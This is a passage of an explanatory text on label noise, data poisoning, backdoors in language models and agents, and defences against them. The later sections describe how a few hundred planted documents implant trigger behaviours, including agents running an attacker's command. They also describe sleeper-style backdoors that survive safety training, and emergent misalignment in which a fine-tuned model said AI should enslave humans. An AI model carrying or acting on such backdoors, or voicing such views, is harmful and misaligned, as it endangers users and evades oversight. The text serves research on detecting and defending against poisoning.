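A small convolutional network trained on MNIST with 100 random labels for every correct one still classified 91% of clean test images correctly, while a network with no hidden layer classified about 40% correctly. A large network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for every correct one reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, with five random labels for every correct one, a network's top five guesses included the right class for 70% of images.

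These results depend on having enough correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct examples fixed and added examples with noisy labels. In practice, mistakes usually replace correct labels, which they found does more harm. To reach 90% on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct examples when each came with ten random labels, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Accuracy depended strongly on the number of correct examples up to a critical amount, then levelled off. A developer with a small dataset may therefore see a much steeper decline than the headline figures suggest.

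*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy at any noise rate below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The proof assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes and that the training set grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for a training set of any particular size.

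### Memorising wrong labels

A well-known experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. Several networks still learned all or nearly all of the training labels, but classified only about 10% of test images correctly, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of about 1.3 million random labels and classified 0.11% of the test images correctly.

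The two results are compatible. When all the labels are random, no label is more common than the others, so a network can only memorise. The experiment shows that networks have ample capacity to memorise mistakes, and that high accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the labels are correct. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all the labels, and errors on new images rose steadily with the share that were corrupted.

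Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images with conflicting labels, but they got essentially the same results in a check on MNIST where the noisy images were all different. This suggests that the tolerance they found did not arise just because no network could memorise all the conflicting labels.

Networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of training images. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the noise. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and saw the same two phases. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many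 images with a wrong label, but it later predicted the wrong labels it had been trained on.

Suppose, for example, that a network trains on 100 similar photographs of cats, 80 labelled "cat" and 20 labelled "dog", and let $p$ be the probability it gives to "cat". The correct labels push $p$ up with a total strength of $80(1-p)$, and the wrong ones push it down with a total strength of $20p$.

| Probability of "cat" | Push towards "cat" | Push towards "dog" |
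|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 |

At first the correct labels dominate, and the network learns what the cats have in common. At 0.8 the correct and wrong labels balance, and each wrong label now pushes four times as hard as each correct one. After that, training can reduce the loss further only by memorising details that single out individual photographs. Liu and colleagues proved that a simple linear classifier goes through the same phases, so the phases are not unique to deep networks.

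The usual advice is *early stopping*, which means holding back some correctly labelled examples and ending the training when accuracy on them peaks. But the network also learns rare, correct examples late, such as a cow on a beach, so stopping early can prevent it from learning them. Developers can instead slow memorisation. Dropout did this best among the methods that Arpit and colleagues compared. Liu and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the network towards the answers it gave before it memorised the errors.

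Newer work suggests that large networks may not need early stopping. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs. The training data also included 1,400 pictures of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks did best after they had memorised every car, and hardly declined afterwards. The pattern also held when the random labels were on cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derived such behaviour for a simpler kind of learner, but they leave open how it arises in deep networks.

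Networks do not always learn the correct labels before they memorise the wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that did the reverse, on arithmetic problems and on MNIST, when every training step used the whole training set. So it is safer to measure accuracy on clean examples during training than to assume that stopping early will help.

### Errors that all point the same way

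The argument that mistakes cancel out fails when the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a collection has 1,000 correctly labelled dogs and 1,000 cats, of which 200 have long hair. If 200 cats chosen at random are labelled "dog", the error rate is 10%. The error rate is also 10% if the labeller mistakes every long-haired cat for a dog.

| | Random errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Short-haired cats labelled "cat" | 80% | 100% |
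| Long-haired cats labelled "cat" | 80% | 0% |
| Network's answer for long-haired cats | cat | dog |
| True accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on a test set with the same kind of errors | 90% | 100% |

The table is based on the assumption that the network learns the most common label for each kind of animal. With random errors, "cat" is still the most common label for both kinds of cat. With consistent errors, every long-haired cat is mislabelled, and a million more photographs from the same labeller would only reinforce the mistake. The error rate therefore has to stay below $(K-1)/K$ within every group that the network can recognise, and a low error rate over the whole collection does not ensure this.

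The last row is the most worrying. If the same labeller prepared the test set, the network that learned the mistake gets a perfect score, and the network that is always right appears to fail on one image in ten.

The change within a group can also be abrupt. If 40% of long-haired cats are labelled "dog", the network should still classify them as cats, but at 60% it should classify them all as dogs. Rolnick and colleagues found a similar effect when they biased the label noise on MNIST towards particular wrong classes. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

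Real mistakes seem closer to the consistent kind, since people confuse things that look alike. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a statistical test showing that the errors in a large collection of clothing photographs depended on what was in the picture. It also warns that methods for coping with noise can do considerably worse on such errors than on evenly spread ones. The next section covers mistakes planted by an attacker, who can make them as consistent as they like.

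### Mistakes in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. Their method, *confident learning*, starts with a model's class probabilities for examples it has not trained on. It uses these to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many examples, starting with those where another class's probability exceeds the given label's by the most. Five paid workers checked each flagged example, except in two very large collections, where they checked only a sample. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label.

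About half of the flagged examples were errors. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST and 0.54% for CIFAR-10 to 5.83% for ImageNet and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These figures are all lower limits. Experts also examined ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, mostly because a picture showed two classes at once. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true rate for ImageNet is closer to 20%.

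Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. The ranking reversed only on the mislabelled images that had a clear correction. On these images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled images to simulate a test set with more label errors. When the share of mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

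They suggest that larger networks are better at learning the labellers' habits, including the bad ones, as in the long-haired cat example. But part of the reversal may come from how they selected the images. They used images whose labels differed from a ResNet-50's predictions, and each corrected label was the alternative that network had scored highest. This gives similar networks an advantage, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second.

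Confident learning also tends to miss consistent errors, because a model that has learned a mistake will be confident in it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) measured this on a collection of scanned documents, which seven people reviewed over about two years. The reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning estimated the error rate at 2% to 6%, and found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels.

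Test-set errors matter more as models improve. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is always right scores about 95%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) makes this point about tests of word meaning, where the remaining label errors now determine which model ranks first.

Label errors can also become concentrated in hard tests, because researchers often build these tests from examples that earlier models got wrong. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and a model is right on 90% of the remaining examples. The model's own mistakes then account for 9.5% of the whole set, and it is marked wrong on up to another 5% because of the labels. Up to about a third of the "hard" examples would be mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that selecting images this way concentrates label errors in vision benchmarks.

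Tests for language models have similar faults. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, and notes that a new version of Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, revised 28 of the 89 tasks. Its own audit of Arabic tests removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions, including 18.2% of those in one medical test. Translated tests were particularly prone to errors, because translation can change which answer is correct.

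In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) traced some benchmark errors to older datasets whose answers the benchmarks had copied without checking. Land used a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious questions, and 81% of those were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others.

Whether a label is wrong is not always clear, especially when it records a preference. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. One language model judged the human choice wrong in 191 of the 450 flagged pairs. At least two of three models agreed on 118 of these, and all three agreed on only 38.

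### Errors in text for language models

Language models learn from text that contains many contradictory claims, and the arithmetic of label noise seems to apply to them too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on problems where half of the answers were correct and half were false. When all the false answers followed one consistent rule, a model preferred the true answer in only 47% of comparisons, which is about chance. When the false answers were split between two rules, the figure rose to 79%.

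True answers were as common as false ones in both cases, but with two rules each false answer was only half as common as the true one. The models apparently tended to give the most frequent answer, whether or not it was true. If this holds for larger models, a popular misconception that people always repeat in the same form is more dangerous than a greater number of unrelated mistakes.

The kind of error matters in worked solutions too. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that language models tolerate many isolated errors, such as miscalculations, but are very sensitive to even a few logical errors that spoil every later step.

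Random noise can also be harmful. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights on clean text mixed with random material. The noise could make training *diverge*, meaning that the loss climbs instead of continuing to fall. The risk depended on the type and amount of noise and on the size of the model. The argument that random errors cancel does not rule out this kind of abrupt failure in the training process.

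Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training on error-free text still leads models to make false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

### Training on model output

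Some of the text on the web now comes from language models, so new models train partly on the mistakes of older ones. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) drew attention to *model collapse*, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines as a gradual loss of performance when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before.

When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose 1% of texts mention a certain disease, and each new model learns only from 100 texts that its predecessor wrote. Even if the first model copies the frequencies perfectly and writes nothing false, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of its 100 texts mentions the disease. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it.

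This example assumes that each generation throws the old data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared that case with one in which model output is added to the original data. The error kept growing with each generation when new data replaced the old, but soon levelled off when the data accumulated.

Real developers are probably closer to the second case, since the old text still exists and they have good reason to keep it. But a model with a stable error may no longer be improving. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of model-generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Keeping the original data therefore seems to prevent a collapse, but it does not make model output as useful as new human text.

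## Deliberately poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of training data. Random label errors mostly cancel out, and correct labels usually outnumber them. An attacker can plant examples that agree with one another, so they don't cancel out, and that concern something clean data hardly ever contains, so correct labels don't outnumber them.

### Why a few planted examples can be enough

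Suppose a collection has 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, and an attacker adds 20 pictures of cats with a small blue square in one corner, all labelled "dog". Mislabelling 20 of the original cats at random, or 0.4% of them, would have no noticeable effect. The planted pictures are just as rare, but they are the only ones with a blue square, so every blue square in the collection is labelled "dog".

More clean data does little to correct this. In a simple classifier whose scores are weighted sums, a training step changes the weight from input $i$ to class $k$ by

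$$\Delta w_{ki} = \eta\,(y_k - p_k)\,x_i$$

where $y_k - p_k$ is the push on the score of class $k$ from the previous section, and $x_i$ is the value of the input. If input $i$ measures the blue square, $x_i$ is zero in every clean picture. Clean pictures therefore leave this weight alone, whether there are ten thousand of them or ten million, and the planted ones all push it the same way.

In a deep network, the weights that respond to the square also help process other features, so training on clean pictures can disturb what the network learned from the planted ones. This catastrophic forgetting would be welcome. But none of the clean pictures directly contradicts the planted ones, so the forgetting may be slow or incomplete.

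### Lost accuracy and hidden backdoors

Early research on poisoning mostly aimed to make a classifier worse overall. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio et al., 2012) attacked classifiers that separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single added example did considerable damage, and the error rate on handwritten digits rose to between 15% and 20%.

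A support vector machine is unusually vulnerable to this attack because only the examples near the boundary determine where the boundary runs. One well-placed example can therefore have a disproportionate influence, like the single unit that supplies half of an output. According to the survey, this kind of attack also requires full knowledge of the algorithm and its training data. The result is thus weak evidence about deep networks, whose weights depend on all the examples. The attack is also the easier kind to notice, since a developer who tests the classifier on clean digits will find the extra errors.

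A *backdoor* is harmful behaviour that a network learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger is present. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a dishonest trainer, paid to train a network for a user, could deliver one that performed as well as the best available networks on the user's own test images but misbehaved on inputs the trainer had chosen. They built backdoored classifiers, first for handwritten digits and then for US street signs.

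Ordinary testing does not detect this poisoning, because the user's test images do not contain the trigger. A curve of clean accuracy against the amount of poison would be almost flat and look like perfect tolerance, even if the network got every image with the trigger wrong. The blue square in the example above would have the same effect.

### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of a language model's training text, such as 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that this share would amount to an unrealistic number of planted documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

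They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, so the amount of clean text grew in proportion to model size. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

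The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test whether it worked, Souly and colleagues gave the models 300 clean text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the models' continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated.

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
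|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack failed on all four model sizes with 100 poisoned documents but worked on all of them with 250, even though the poison's share of the training text was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show that with 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 for the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, all four models ended between about 355 and 460.

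The number of poisoned documents therefore predicted success much better than their share of the training text did. This is roughly what the weight formula suggests, since clean text without the trigger does little to counteract the poisoning. Souly and colleagues note that larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

The effect also appeared abruptly in the two largest models. The trigger did almost nothing until they had trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and perplexity then climbed steeply. These models are brittle, as defined in the first section, to increases in the number of poisoned documents, and a test with 100 documents would have suggested that they were safe.

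In two smaller sets of experiments, Souly and colleagues again found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. In the first, they resumed the training of a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the second, they poisoned *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

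### What the study leaves open

An attacker would usually want something worse than gibberish. The study also tested a more harmful behaviour, in which a fine-tuned model answered dangerous requests whenever the trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples mattered most there too. But to plant this behaviour, an attacker would need access to fine-tuning data, which developers usually collect more carefully than web text. For poisoned web text, the study tested only gibberish and the change of language. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules, which were harder to plant in earlier work.

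The study also did not test whether a backdoor survives the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but its small tests suggest that many would not. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Training on examples of German questions with English answers nearly removed it from the 6.9-billion-weight model, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

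That last result offers limited reassurance because the examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot write such examples. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors they had deliberately trained into models survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. However, they had added the backdoors during fine-tuning rather than through web text.

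### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both open questions together. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to make it an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. The poison was meant to teach the models to run a program from the attacker when the trigger appeared.

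The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. One trigger was text that can occur naturally in a user's request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

| Model size (weights) | Naturally occurring trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
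| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These backdoors therefore survived clean training and grew stronger with size. However, counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more dependable than it is. If all prompts were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, an 8% success rate per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. Even an 8% rate is serious if thousands of people use the agent.

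Planting a harmful action that survives later training seems to take much more poison than planting gibberish, at least for small models. Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, or 0.0005% of the text, in a single run with the rare trigger and the largest model. The harmful command then appeared on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full amount. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that had reliably produced gibberish. Every model in this study read the same amount of text, so the results cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as training sets grow.

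Larger models do not always retain more of what an attacker plants. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions without any trigger, such as a preference for one aircraft manufacturer over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. One likely reason the two studies differ is that ordinary text often discusses well-known companies, so it contains far more evidence against a planted opinion than against a planted trigger. But the studies also used different models and measures, so this explanation remains a guess.

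### Medical misinformation

False medical claims in training data can do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added false articles written by a language model to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the researchers generated 150,000 articles in 24 hours. When they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, harmful content in the trained model's answers rose by 4.8%.

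The 4.8% increase is modest, and much smaller than the effect of a successful backdoor. This fits the pattern for planted opinions, since the Pile also contains much accurate medical writing. But the poison made up only 0.001% of the text, and the increase could affect any patient or doctor who asked about the topic.

The most popular public tests for medical language models could not detect the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where the study's lead investigator works. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, another study from 2025, found a similar result for GPT-4o, which scored about as well on standard medical tests after fine-tuning on poisoned data as before. Exam questions test broad knowledge, so a model can give dangerous advice on one topic and lose almost no marks.

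To catch harmful answers, Alber and colleagues compared a model's output with a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Here too, a symbolic component checks a neural network, and it works whether the error came from an attacker or an honest mistake. But it missed the other 8% or so, and it can check only relationships that someone has recorded.

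### Whether anyone can tamper with web data

All these researchers poisoned their own copies of the data. A real attacker has to get text or images into a collection that someone else assembles. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this and examines ten popular web-scale datasets. The first takes advantage of the many datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. Whoever later controls an address also controls what a developer downloads from it. The second targets websites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, when a dataset's makers copy them at predictable times. Moderators may remove a false edit within minutes, but if the site is copied before they do, the edit stays in the copy.

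Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. Their work showed that an attack was feasible, but not that attacks are common. A successful attack would also be hard to notice.

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one recent training collection, so Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could poison other web pages through public comment sections. They scanned 181,857 web pages from a public archive, replaced existing comments in their own copies with planted text, and ran those copies through the usual steps for preparing training data.

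About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. The planted text survived the conversion to plain text on 71.9% of those, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed all the filters. The probability that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated posting.

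The attack is probably somewhat harder than this estimate suggests. The estimate counts every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, although many sites require an account or remove spam. The planted comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the 250 documents in the joint study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not be enough. The same analysis found that planting text in online advertisements would fail completely because that text never reaches the archived page. Claims that anyone can poison a language model by posting online therefore need to specify where the text is posted and how much of it reaches the training data.

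### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

In the cases so far, a model learned roughly what the planted examples taught. Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that harmful examples can also affect behaviour they don't cover. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending dangerous actions or stating that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions, while the original model never did.

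The flawed code alone does not explain this, because the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something more general from the examples, such as that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users. Betley and colleagues could also hide the effect behind a trigger, so that the model behaved normally in tests that did not include the trigger.

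Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the effect in other models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. One of these models had only half a billion weights. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect, which suggests that the damage can be easy to repair once somebody notices it.

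The effect is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar directions on the training examples and on unrelated questions. In the pattern associator of 1986, new training likewise changed the answers to old inputs in proportion to how much those inputs overlapped with the new ones. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules to avoid the effect, but none clearly improved the model's behaviour while teaching it the narrow task equally well.

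A company could also cause this kind of failure by accident if it fine-tunes a model on carelessly chosen answers. It would miss the failure if it tested the model only on the task it had trained it for.

### Training many models and taking a vote

Some defences guarantee a limit on the effect of poisoned data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate portions, trains one classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. As *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes, a fixed formula assigns each example to a portion based only on that example's content. A planted example therefore cannot affect where the others go, and it can change at most one vote because it is in only one portion.

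Suppose there are 50 classifiers, of which 31 vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and 7 vote for other animals. The most harmful thing one planted example can do is to move a vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead by two. After nine planted examples, the vote is at worst 22 to 21, and "cat" still wins. A tenth could make it 21 to 22. In general, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the answer is safe against

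$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

planted examples, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Here $(31-12)/2 = 9.5$, so $r$ is 9 whichever class wins ties. If an attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, each alteration can affect two portions, because the altered example may move from one to another. The guarantee then covers only four.

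The guarantee doesn't depend on what the planted examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool classifiers trained without poisoning. If the blue square worked as an adversarial input on its own, it would fool them even if the training data were clean.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against nine insertions on CIFAR-10, and against more than 500 on the much easier MNIST digits. The method lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from very little data. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 portions, each classifier gets only 1,000 images, and the combined vote was right on about 70% of clean test images, compared with about 95% for a single network trained on everything. As with randomized smoothing, a certified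 answer can still be wrong.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers in a controlled way. Much larger gains may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture* argues that, if its central conjecture is true, this kind of voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the learning method that needs the fewest examples.

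The method would be hard to apply to large language models. Even when all $k$ models agree, their vote is guaranteed to withstand at most $k/2$ planted documents, so guaranteeing safety against 250 such documents would take at least 500 models, each trained on at most 1/500 of the text.

### Filters, records and searches for backdoors

Developers of language models mostly depend on defences that need less computation but offer no guarantees. They already filter web text for quality. In Graf and colleagues' test, the filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of comparable pages with ordinary comments, so nearly all of the protection came from discarding low-quality pages in general rather than from recognising the planted text.

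A filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, because a small number can be enough for an attack to work. If it removes 90% of them, an attacker who plants 2,500 still gets 250 into the training data. Mistakenly discarding some clean documents is less of a problem, because a developer with a billion documents can lose a few million without much harm, unless those include most of the collection's material on a rare topic.

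Some kinds of poison are easier to remove than others. Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Hu and colleagues warn that their most effective poison was ordinary prose, which is hard to filter out. The gibberish in the joint study may therefore be among the easiest kinds of poison to catch.

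Provenance records deal with tampering more directly. A dataset's makers can store a digital fingerprint of each file, and anyone who downloads the file later can check that it still matches. Carlini and colleagues added support for such checks to the most popular program for downloading these datasets. They also suggest copying editable websites in a random order, or waiting before adding new edits so that moderators have time to reverse malicious ones. A matching fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was recorded, so it can't reveal a file that was harmful from the start.

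If poisoned data gets through, the developer can still look for a backdoor in the finished model, but ordinary tests are nearly useless for finding one. The agents in Hu and colleagues' study never produced the harmful command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on another set without the trigger. Their general abilities also matched those of unpoisoned models.

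Guessing the trigger is not much more promising. A three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{14}$ possibilities, and testing a similar phrase may not reveal that the guess was close. One of the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but refused 93% of the time when the phrase was only similar. More efficient methods are designed to reconstruct the trigger or detect unusual activity inside the network, and the next section considers how far explanations can help. Souly and colleagues describe defence against backdoors in language models as an unsolved problem, and note that checking inputs for anomalies can produce false alarms because real text contains many of them.

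The limits on an agent's actions that help against prompt injection also help against backdoors, because a backdoored agent still has to run the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues recommend such limits, which work whatever the trigger is. These limits don't protect against a poisoned medical model, because the harm comes from the answer itself.

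## Whether explanations reveal these failures

An explanation should reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. For example, it should show that a classifier recognised a cow by the grass around it, or lead a developer to a planted trigger. To do this, it has to depend on what the system computed. If an explanation would sound equally convincing whether the classifier used the cow's shape or the grass, it can't help a user tell which one the classifier used.

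### Rule traces and feature attribution

A symbolic program can list the rules it applied. A doctor could ask MYCIN how it had reached a conclusion and get back the relevant rules in English. Such a trace is accurate because the program reaches its conclusions by applying those rules, and a doctor who disagrees with a rule can point to it. But the trace omits anything the rules leave out. MYCIN could correctly list every rule behind its prescription of two weeks of tetracycline for the cholera patient without mentioning the diarrhoea.

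A trace can also be too long to read. Suppose each rule has four conditions, and each condition needs another rule to establish it. A conclusion five levels up then depends on 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 rule applications. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used in the 1980s to configure computer orders, grew to thousands of rules and became hard to maintain. Anyone could read a single rule, but it was much harder to understand how thousands of them interacted.

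One could print every multiplication in a neural network too, and the result would be exact but unreadable. Researchers therefore often use *feature attribution*, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Take a classifier that uses only two measurements, each between 0 and 1. These are the amount of grass in a photograph, $x_1$, and how much the main shape resembles a cow, $x_2$. It answers "cow" if this score is positive:

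$$S = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2$$

The *gradient* is the rate at which the score changes with each input, here 3 for grass and 1 for shape. A photograph has one gradient per pixel, and software displays these as a *saliency map*, in which the pixels that affect the score most are brightest. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives that input's contribution to the score, which is exact for a linear model like this one.

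| Photograph | Grass | Shape | Contribution of grass | Contribution of shape | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a pasture | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | cow |
| Cow on a beach | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.2 | not a cow |
| Empty pasture | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | cow |

The answer in the top row is right, but its contributions already suggest the two errors below it.

LIME, another common method, doesn't need access to the inside of the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe how it works. LIME makes many altered copies $x'$ of an input $x$, obtains the model's output $f(x')$ for each, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

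$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\big[f(x')-g(x')\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(x')$ is larger for copies close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations. In the cow example, lowering grass by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.3, and lowering shape by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, so a fit without the penalty recovers weights of 3 for grass and 1 for shape. SHAP also tests altered copies, but it uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit. Its attributions must add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

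### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map of a real network is harder to check, because nobody knows in advance what it should show. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested only whether a map changes when the network does. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's behaviour should change too.

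Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. In maps that multiply the gradient by the input, the positive and negative scores became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible. That outline comes from the input, since a black pixel has a value of zero and gets a score of zero whatever the weights are.
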